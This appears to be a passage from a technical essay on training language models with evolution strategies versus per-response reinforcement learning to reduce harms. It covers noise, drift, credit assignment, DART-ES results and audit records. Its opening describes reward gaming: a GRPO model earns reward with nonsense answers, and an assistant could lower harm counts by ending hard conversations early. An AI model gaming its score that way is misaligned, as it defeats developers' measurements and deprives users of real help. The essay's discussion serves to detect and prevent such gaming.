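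A less reassuring explanation is that ES may also have avoided the loophole because it was less likely to find it. The ES models used greedy decoding, so a nonsense answer could earn reward only once it had become some perturbed model's most probable response, whereas GRPO needed to sample it only once. In that case, a longer run or a larger population would be riskier. A direct test would be to add ES noise to the weights of a GRPO model that games the score. If its score collapses, the loophole is narrow and averaging does protect against it. If the score holds up, ES was probably slower to find the loophole.

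The best protection is a better score, such as harms per completed task instead of harms alone. This ratio is harder to game because an assistant that avoids harm by ending difficult conversations early also completes fewer tasks. Since ES can use any number as a score, the developer can also include a KL penalty and measure the divergence on unrelated prompts. The developer should keep at least one important measure, such as how often users have to ask the same question again, out of the score as an independent check.

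### Training on noise

Outcome noise can almost completely hide the true differences between perturbed models. ES then moves the parameters toward whichever models scored well by chance, and the program reports no error.

Hoy and colleagues prove that if the true score is the same everywhere, training becomes a random walk with full-length steps. Their formulas also show that this is hard to detect from the weights. With 4 billion weights, 30 models and a score that changes linearly with the weights, the average squared step length is less than one part in 100 million larger with perfect scores than with pure noise.

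A training log can make a failed run look successful. Suppose 30 models all have a true harm rate of 1% and each holds 1,000 conversations. The luckiest will typically cause about four harms, compared with an expected ten. A chart of the best score at each step would therefore show a harm rate of around 0.4% throughout a run that learned nothing. The population's average score is also a poor estimate of the parent's score, because the perturbed models can all score worse than the parent.

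The model drifts as far in a stalled run as in a successful one, so it can lose earlier abilities without gaining anything. A run can also stall after a good start, once the easy improvements are gone and the remaining differences are smaller than the noise. The developer then needs larger cohorts, shared prompts or a larger σ, and should return to the last version of the model that showed a real improvement.

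### What to measure

These five measurements cover all three failures:

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Parent's score on new cohorts | no improvement over the original model |
| Scores of the same perturbed models on two separate cohorts | no correlation between the two sets |
| Distance from the original weights | far from √(α²Td/N) |
| Several unrelated benchmarks | a steady decline in any of them |
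| Outcomes for each group of users | one group gets worse while the average improves |

**Parent's score.** The unperturbed model's score matters most because users will receive that model. It should be measured on cohorts whose prompts played no part in training. Distinguishing a harm rate of 0.8% from 1% takes about 35,000 conversations with each model, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. One training step uses 30,000 conversations, so checking every 50 steps adds little to the total. If the developer uses these scores to pick the best of many versions, the chosen version should be scored again on a new cohort, because its winning score will partly reflect luck.

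**Scoring the same perturbed models twice** shows whether their differences are real. The correlation between the two sets of scores estimates the share of the variance that comes from true differences, and it is zero in expectation if the scores are pure noise. In the running example, this share is about 9% with cohorts of 1,000, and detecting the correlation reliably takes about 930 models. With cohorts of 10,000, the share is 50% and about 30 models are enough, so this check should use larger cohorts than training does. A positive correlation doesn't guarantee progress, because differences caused by curvature also repeat.

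**Drift.** For a 7-billion-weight model trained for 500 steps with α = 0.0005 and N = 30, the expected distance from its starting weights is about 171. A measurement near that value is normal and doesn't show whether the model has learned anything. A much smaller one suggests that rounding is erasing updates. Hoy and colleagues found that one normalization layer in Qwen hadn't moved at all in 500 steps, possibly for this reason. A much larger distance could mean the program is applying some updates more than once.

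A developer should run several benchmarks unrelated to the training task and look at each score separately. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, Ba and colleagues found that ES raised average accuracy on five unrelated tasks by 0.1 points, but accuracy on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, fell from 27.6% to 24.9%. GRPO caused almost the same drop, so this isn't a weakness of ES alone.

**Groups of users.** An aggregate outcome can improve while a small group of users is harmed more often. Suppose 5% of an assistant's users are not fluent in its main language, and 2% of these users' conversations cause harm. Training could double that rate to 4% while the overall rate falls from 1% to 0.9%, because the other 95% of users benefit. A training cohort of 1,000 conversations would include only about 50 from the smaller group, and expected harms among them would rise only from one to two. Detecting the change reliably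 takes about 1,100 of the group's conversations with the model before training and as many after. Sampling the group directly requires far fewer conversations than waiting for it to appear in 23,000 ordinary ones.

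## Choosing between scoring the policy and crediting responses

When a developer can trace each harm to a conversation, reinforcement learning that credits conversations individually is usually the better way to lower a harm rate. ES becomes a serious option when the developer knows only the total number of harms. Even then, it may not outperform reinforcement learning, because it avoids one source of error but introduces another.

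### Three estimates of one gradient

Suppose the developer wants to lower the harm rate and uses T conversations per training step, in cohorts of M. For each response, let u be the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in weight space that makes the response more likely. Averaged over the responses the policy might give, u is zero. There are three ways to estimate how the weights affect the harm rate:

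- **Credit per response.** Multiply each response's u by the harm in its own conversation, minus the average harm.
- **Shared outcome.** Add up the u of all M responses and multiply the sum by the cohort's harm rate, minus its average.
- **ES.** Perturb the weights and multiply the noise by the cohort's harm rate, minus its average.

The second estimate treats the conversations as a team of agents sharing one reward. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) notes that when agents share weights, the overall gradient is the sum of their individual gradients, so the estimate is correct on average.

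The shared estimate is much noisier, though. It expands into M² products, each of which multiplies one conversation's harm by one response's u. In M of them, the harm and the u come from the same conversation, and these products make up the per-response estimate. In the other M² − M, they come from different conversations. Those products average zero, but each adds about as much variance as a matching one, so the shared estimate has about M times the variance of the per-response estimate.

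In the table, v is the variance of harm in one conversation (0.0099 at a 1% harm rate), and U is the average squared length of u. The ES row uses the earlier variance formulas, with one model per direction.

| Estimate | Total variance |
|---|---|
| Credit per response | v × U / T |
| Shared outcome | M × v × U / T |
| ES | (d/σ²) × v / T + M × d‖g‖² / T |

With cohorts of 1,000, an estimate from 30,000 conversations with shared outcomes is only as accurate as one from 30 conversations with individual credit. Research on teams of agents has found the same pattern. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves that the extra variance from a shared reward grows linearly with the number of agents. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) points out that the batch must then grow with the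 team to keep the error constant.

The penalty depends on how many conversations share an outcome, and the developer can sometimes change that number. If an assistant holds 1,000 conversations a day, counting complaints hourly instead of daily reduces the number to about 42 and the variance by a factor of 24.

For ES, the noise term contains neither M nor the response length, while U grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Salimans and colleagues therefore recommend ES when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects and there is no good estimate of future reward. But ES has the factor d/σ² instead, which is 7 × 10¹⁵ for 7 billion weights and σ = 0.001.

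ES has less noise than the shared estimate only if M × U exceeds that number. A cohort of 1,000 responses contains 500,000 tokens, so the squared gradient of a single token's log-probability would have to average 14 billion. With a gradient that large, moving the weights a distance of 0.001 along it would change the log-probability by about 118. Real gradients are almost certainly much smaller, so even the shared estimate has lower total variance than ES.

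Total variance exaggerates the problem, however. ES spreads its error evenly over all directions, most of which may be flat. A policy gradient's error lies along the gradients of actual responses, where the model's behavior is sensitive. If only 100 directions are curved, all equally, then d is 100 when calculating damage. The threshold then drops from 14 billion to 200 per token, counting only the part of the gradient in those directions.

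Nobody appears to have measured these quantities in a full-size language model, so we can't tell from theory whether ES beats crediting every response with a shared outcome. ES is much less likely to beat crediting each response individually, because the threshold for that is 1,000 times higher.

Low variance also doesn't guarantee a useful gradient estimate. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) gives a toy example in which each agent makes a yes-or-no choice. As the team grows, the variance of the estimated policy gradient falls because the estimate is nearly always zero, but the chance of a step in the right direction falls exponentially. The same could happen when an outcome requires every response in a large cohort to be right.

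### Exploring in weights or in actions

*Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) derives upper bounds on the number of samples each approach needs to reach weights where the squared length of the gradient is at most e. Here p is the number of dimensions in one action and H is the number of actions in an episode.

| Where the method explores | Samples needed, without constants |
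|---|---|
| Weights | d² / e³ |
| Actions | p²H⁴ / e⁴ |

The second bound doesn't contain d because the method can compute how the weights affect each action. It only has to estimate which change in the action would help, and the chain rule converts that into a change in the weights. When the environment has little randomness, the first bound improves to d²/e².

Their experiments agree with the bounds, at a small scale. In one, a network with 21,840 weights classified handwritten digits and was trained only on whether each guess was right. Exploring actions worked better than exploring weights in this task, which had one action per episode and many weights. In the others, linear policies controlled two simulated robots. Given the same number of samples, exploring actions worked better for short episodes and exploring weights worked better for long ones.

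For a rough estimate of where the bounds cross for an assistant, we can treat each token as a one-dimensional action and ignore e and the constants. The bounds then cross at H = √d, which for 7 billion weights is about 84,000 tokens, or 167 responses of 500 tokens each. A single response is far shorter than that, which favors crediting responses, while a cohort of 1,000 responses scored as one episode has 500,000 tokens, which favors ES.

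This calculation illustrates the trade-off, but its numbers aren't realistic for a pretrained model. For 7 billion weights, d² is about 5 × 10¹⁹, but Qiu and colleagues trained a model that size on Countdown with 3 million responses. The analysis assumes a smooth objective, and the objective isn't smooth under greedy decoding. It also applies one limit on curvature to every direction, which is far too pessimistic if a pretrained model has only a few curved directions.

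The bound for actions is probably too pessimistic as well. It applies to an algorithm that perturbs one continuous action per episode and multiplies the result by H. Language models choose discrete tokens, and a policy gradient uses every token, so its variance grows nearly linearly with response length.

Vemula and colleagues also assume that the method can't return to the same state, which rules out comparing two actions from one starting point. A language model's state is the text so far, so a developer can restore it and sample several continuations, as GRPO does with a prompt. This gives action-space methods an advantage that the analysis leaves out, although it disappears with live users, who won't have the same conversation twice. Their assumption that the total cost has a limit independent of episode length does hold for a harm rate, which can't exceed 1.

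### Working out each response's contribution

When an outcome depends on many responses, a developer can use ES, give every response the same reward, or estimate how much each response contributed. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes a method of the third kind, which subtracts from the shared reward what the reward would have been if one agent had taken a default action. In a cohort of conversations, each conversation takes the place of an agent, and the simplest default is to leave it out.

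Suppose a cohort contains 10 harms and 500 completed tasks, or 0.02 harms per completed task. Removing a conversation with one harm and no completed task changes the ratio to 9/500, so that conversation had raised it by 0.002. Removing a harmless conversation with one completed task changes the ratio to 10/499, so that conversation had lowered it by about 0.00004. A harm therefore counts 50 times as much as a completed task, the same weighting as in the recalculated reward R × c − h. If the outcome is instead the number of distinct novels recommended, a response contributes 1 if no other response in the cohort recommended the same title and 0 otherwise.

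This method generally needs the reward function, a simulator that can be reset, or a learned approximation of the reward. In these examples, the developer knows the formula and has a record for each conversation, so the calculation takes almost no effort. The method can't divide a daily complaint count among responses if the complaints haven't been traced to individual conversations.

When the outcome is an average over independent conversations, the noise that such methods leave doesn't grow with the number of conversations. Each conversation's contribution is proportional to its own harm minus the average harm of the others, and that average becomes more stable as the cohort grows. Yang and Liu's objection that the noise grows with the size of the team has more force when the agents' actions interact and the method has to learn the values of those actions.

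The paper's remedy uses an engineering model of an efficient system, such as balanced loads across servers, and gives each agent a derivative that points towards that state. It converged within about 10 episodes on average with up to 1,500 agents. A developer has no comparable model of how conversations together produce a satisfied user base.

**Sets of responses.** Researchers disagree about whether to leave responses out when scoring a set together. *SPIRAL* (2026) rules it out, arguing that all responses in a set must share the same reward. Like Orney and colleagues, it credits each response according to the sets that contain it. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses leave-one-out scores for objectives such as pass@k and extends them to leaving out p responses, which gives a range of objectives between the full set score and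 the plain average of individual rewards.

When responses are independent, a given response doesn't affect the score of the others, so subtracting that score doesn't bias the gradient. The gradient can therefore be correct without *SPIRAL*'s rule, which is a feature of its framework.

The two approaches are also closely related, because set scores can be used to calculate credit for individual responses. If a set's score is the average of its responses' results, comparing all the overlapping sets gives each response a credit proportional to its result minus the average of the others' results. But the developer must be able to score many overlapping sets, which again requires a formula and separate records.

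**Learned predictors.** Another option is to train a model to divide the outcome. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) trains a network to predict a team's shared return, then splits the return in proportion to how much attention the network gives each agent's action. The paper calls this a heuristic, and it can blame the wrong action. For example, an assistant often apologizes shortly before a user complains, because something has already gone wrong. A network that predicts complaints might give the apology a lot of attention and therefore much of the blame.

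For delayed outcomes, a predictor removes both the wait and the factor of M, but if the predictor is biased, collecting more conversations won't remove the bias. For example, Han and colleagues trained a model to predict heart reactions, and optimizing for it made Meta's assistant effusive.

A developer using ES can reduce d, the number of weights perturbed, by perturbing only an adapter. An adapter with 20 million weights has 350 times fewer than a 7-billion-weight model, and the total variance falls in proportion. Sarkar and colleagues cite two versions of this approach. Jin and colleagues (2024) applied ES directly to LoRA matrices. Korotyshova and colleagues (2025) first trained adapters on examples, then used CMA-ES to adjust only their singular values, which set the strength of each direction the adapters had learned. The second method reportedly matched GRPO on mathematics in much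 less time.

Training may speed up very little, as it did with MeZO's adapters, so the more dependable benefits are less random drift and a small file for each perturbed model.

*Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* combines the methods differently. It uses ES to vary the responses, taking one response to a prompt from each of several perturbed models. It then rewards the responses by majority vote and uses a policy gradient to train an unperturbed model to make the better ones more likely. This requires backpropagation and a reward for every response, so it isn't suitable when nobody can trace the outcome to individual responses.

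### Restoring information about each problem

Ordinary ES averages each perturbed model's results into one score, which discards information the developer often has about which problems the model solved. Two models that each solve 100 of 200 problems get the same score, even if one of them solved problems that no other model in the population did. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this information without assigning credit to individual responses.

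DART-ES records which perturbed models solved which problems. For each problem, it keeps a running average p of the share of models that succeeded, and gives the problem the weight

0.8 + exp(−3p)

DART-ES gives a problem a weight of 1.8 if no model has solved it and 0.85 if every model solves it. A model's score is the total weight of the problems it solves, and the rest of the update is ordinary ES. Problems that no model solves add nothing to any score, so they don't affect the ranking. DART-ES also repeats problems that some models solved but most did not more often in later batches.

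The reweighting usually makes little difference to an update. On average, only 4.0% to 5.6% of the perturbations switched between favored and disfavored. In one case, two perturbations of a 3-billion-weight model had identical scores under ordinary ES but coefficients of −1.009 and +0.142 after reweighting.

The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K for five models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights.

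| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 63.74% |
| ES | 72.07% |
| GRPO with LoRA | 72.42% |
| GRPO | 73.26% |
| ESSAM | 73.28% |
| DART-ES | 73.53% |

DART-ES beat plain ES on all five models. Its lead over GRPO is 0.27 points, too small to mean much on a test of about 1,300 problems. On Countdown, a 14-billion-parameter model reached 67.9% accuracy with DART-ES, compared with 63.6% with plain ES.

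Each DART-ES step took 15% to 50% less time than a GRPO step and used 21% to 51% less memory per GPU. In the comparison, DART-ES used more responses per problem than GRPO, for example 60 versus eight on Qwen2.5 3B. The larger number of responses is part of the reason its success rates for each problem are informative.

DART-ES would need changes before it could reduce a harm rate. If success means a harmless conversation, a prompt that is safe 99% of the time has a weight of 0.85, and one that leads to harm half the time has a weight of 1.02, so the risky prompt would count only 20% more. With 30 perturbed models, a prompt with a 1% harm rate would show no harm in 74% of steps, so the developer would have to pool prompts by topic. Reweighting also changes the goal, because the weighted score is no longer the harm rate users experience. DART-ES still needs a result for each prompt, so it can't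 use a total complaint count.

### Does harm belong to the policy or to a response?

The choice of method partly reflects a view about where harm comes from. Some harms clearly come from the policy as a whole. If an assistant recommends the same three novels to everyone, each recommendation may be excellent, and the only harm is in the repetition across users. Overconfidence can be similar, since a confident answer that turns out to be wrong may be reasonable on its own but part of a pattern of excessive confidence.

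*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* uses a comparison to natural selection to defend scoring behavior as a whole. Two animals flee from a predator while feeding, but only one remembers where the food was and returns later. Their immediate actions are identical, so we can tell which is better adapted only by looking at their whole lives. The example is less decisive than it seems, because the animals eventually act differently when one goes back for the food, and reinforcement learning over a longer episode could reward that.

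The paper's experiments provide some evidence that scoring the policy leads to more general changes. After training, the researchers measured how consistent the models were between the paired questions used in training and a new prompt that allowed "I don't know" as an answer. For the 3-billion-weight model, consistency rose from 29% to 60% with ES and to 41% with GRPO. ES also gave a better d′ than GRPO in five of six combinations of model size and foreign language, the exception being Korean with the larger model. The ES model had become more accurate as well, which may explain part of the difference.

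The opposing view fits the running example better, because a user who lost an afternoon followed particular advice, and someone can read the conversation and find the mistake. Ignoring that information slows learning and can leave the mistake unexplained.

Scoring the policy and crediting responses are compatible for many outcomes. If the outcome is harms per completed task, for example, the developer can calculate each response's contribution, but the size of that contribution depends on how the policy performs on its other responses.

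### What an auditor loses

An auditor may need to explain why a model came to give certain advice. After ordinary ES, the training record can consist of only random seeds and scores, which are enough to rebuild the models from the original weights, as with MeZO. The auditor can see that one perturbation had 8 harms and another had 12, but not which conversations accounted for the difference.

Reinforcement learning leaves a more useful record, because each response has its own reward. The auditor could search for advice that training rewarded and might find that a judge preferred confident answers. But a penalty doesn't prove that a response was faulty. Suppose the assistant gives 100 users the same advice and one of them is harmed. If the baseline is a 1% harm rate, training penalizes one response by 0.99 and rewards each of the other 99 by 0.01. These effects cancel, so training makes the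 advice neither more nor less likely. An auditor who assumed that penalized responses were faulty would single out one that was identical to the other 99.

Most of the loss under ES is avoidable, because the developer can store the transcripts and any known outcomes even if training uses only their total. At 500 tokens each, the running example's 15 million responses take about 30 GB as plain text. An auditor could then compare the transcripts of high-scoring and low-scoring models, or give the original and final models the same prompts and study the answers that changed. Keeping transcripts from live users creates a privacy risk, however, and if the only outcome was a complaint count, the transcripts can't show with certainty which response caused a complaint.

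### A decision table

Developers should usually choose the method based on the structure of the outcome, because that determines which rewards they can calculate. Better records may help more than a better optimizer. Suppose users report one in ten harms, at random. Crediting individual responses then works as well as it would with a tenth as many fully labeled conversations, whereas sharing one outcome among 1,000 conversations is like having a thousandth as many. But if confused users seldom report harm, the reports are biased, and the developer needs to check that group separately.

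The other considerations matter most when the structure leaves a choice. The table applies them to the assistant whose users sometimes lose an afternoon.

| Consideration | Situation | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome structure | The developer knows which conversations caused harm | Policy gradient with a reward per response |
| Outcome structure | The goal is harms per completed task, with both recorded for each conversation | Policy gradient using each conversation's contribution |
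| Outcome structure | Only a daily complaint count exists | Count complaints in smaller groups if possible, then compare ES with a shared-outcome policy gradient |
| Noise | Perturbed models differ by 0.1 percentage points, and chance adds 0.31 | Individual credit if possible; otherwise ES with shared prompts and a larger total budget |
| Delay | Users leave two weeks after bad advice | Train on an early signal or a predictor, then test finished candidates on live users |
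| Memory | The hardware can run the model but can't train even an adapter with backpropagation | ES, preferably in simulation |
| Need for explanation | The developer must be able to say which advice caused harm | Individual credit; if only ES is practical, store transcripts and outcomes |
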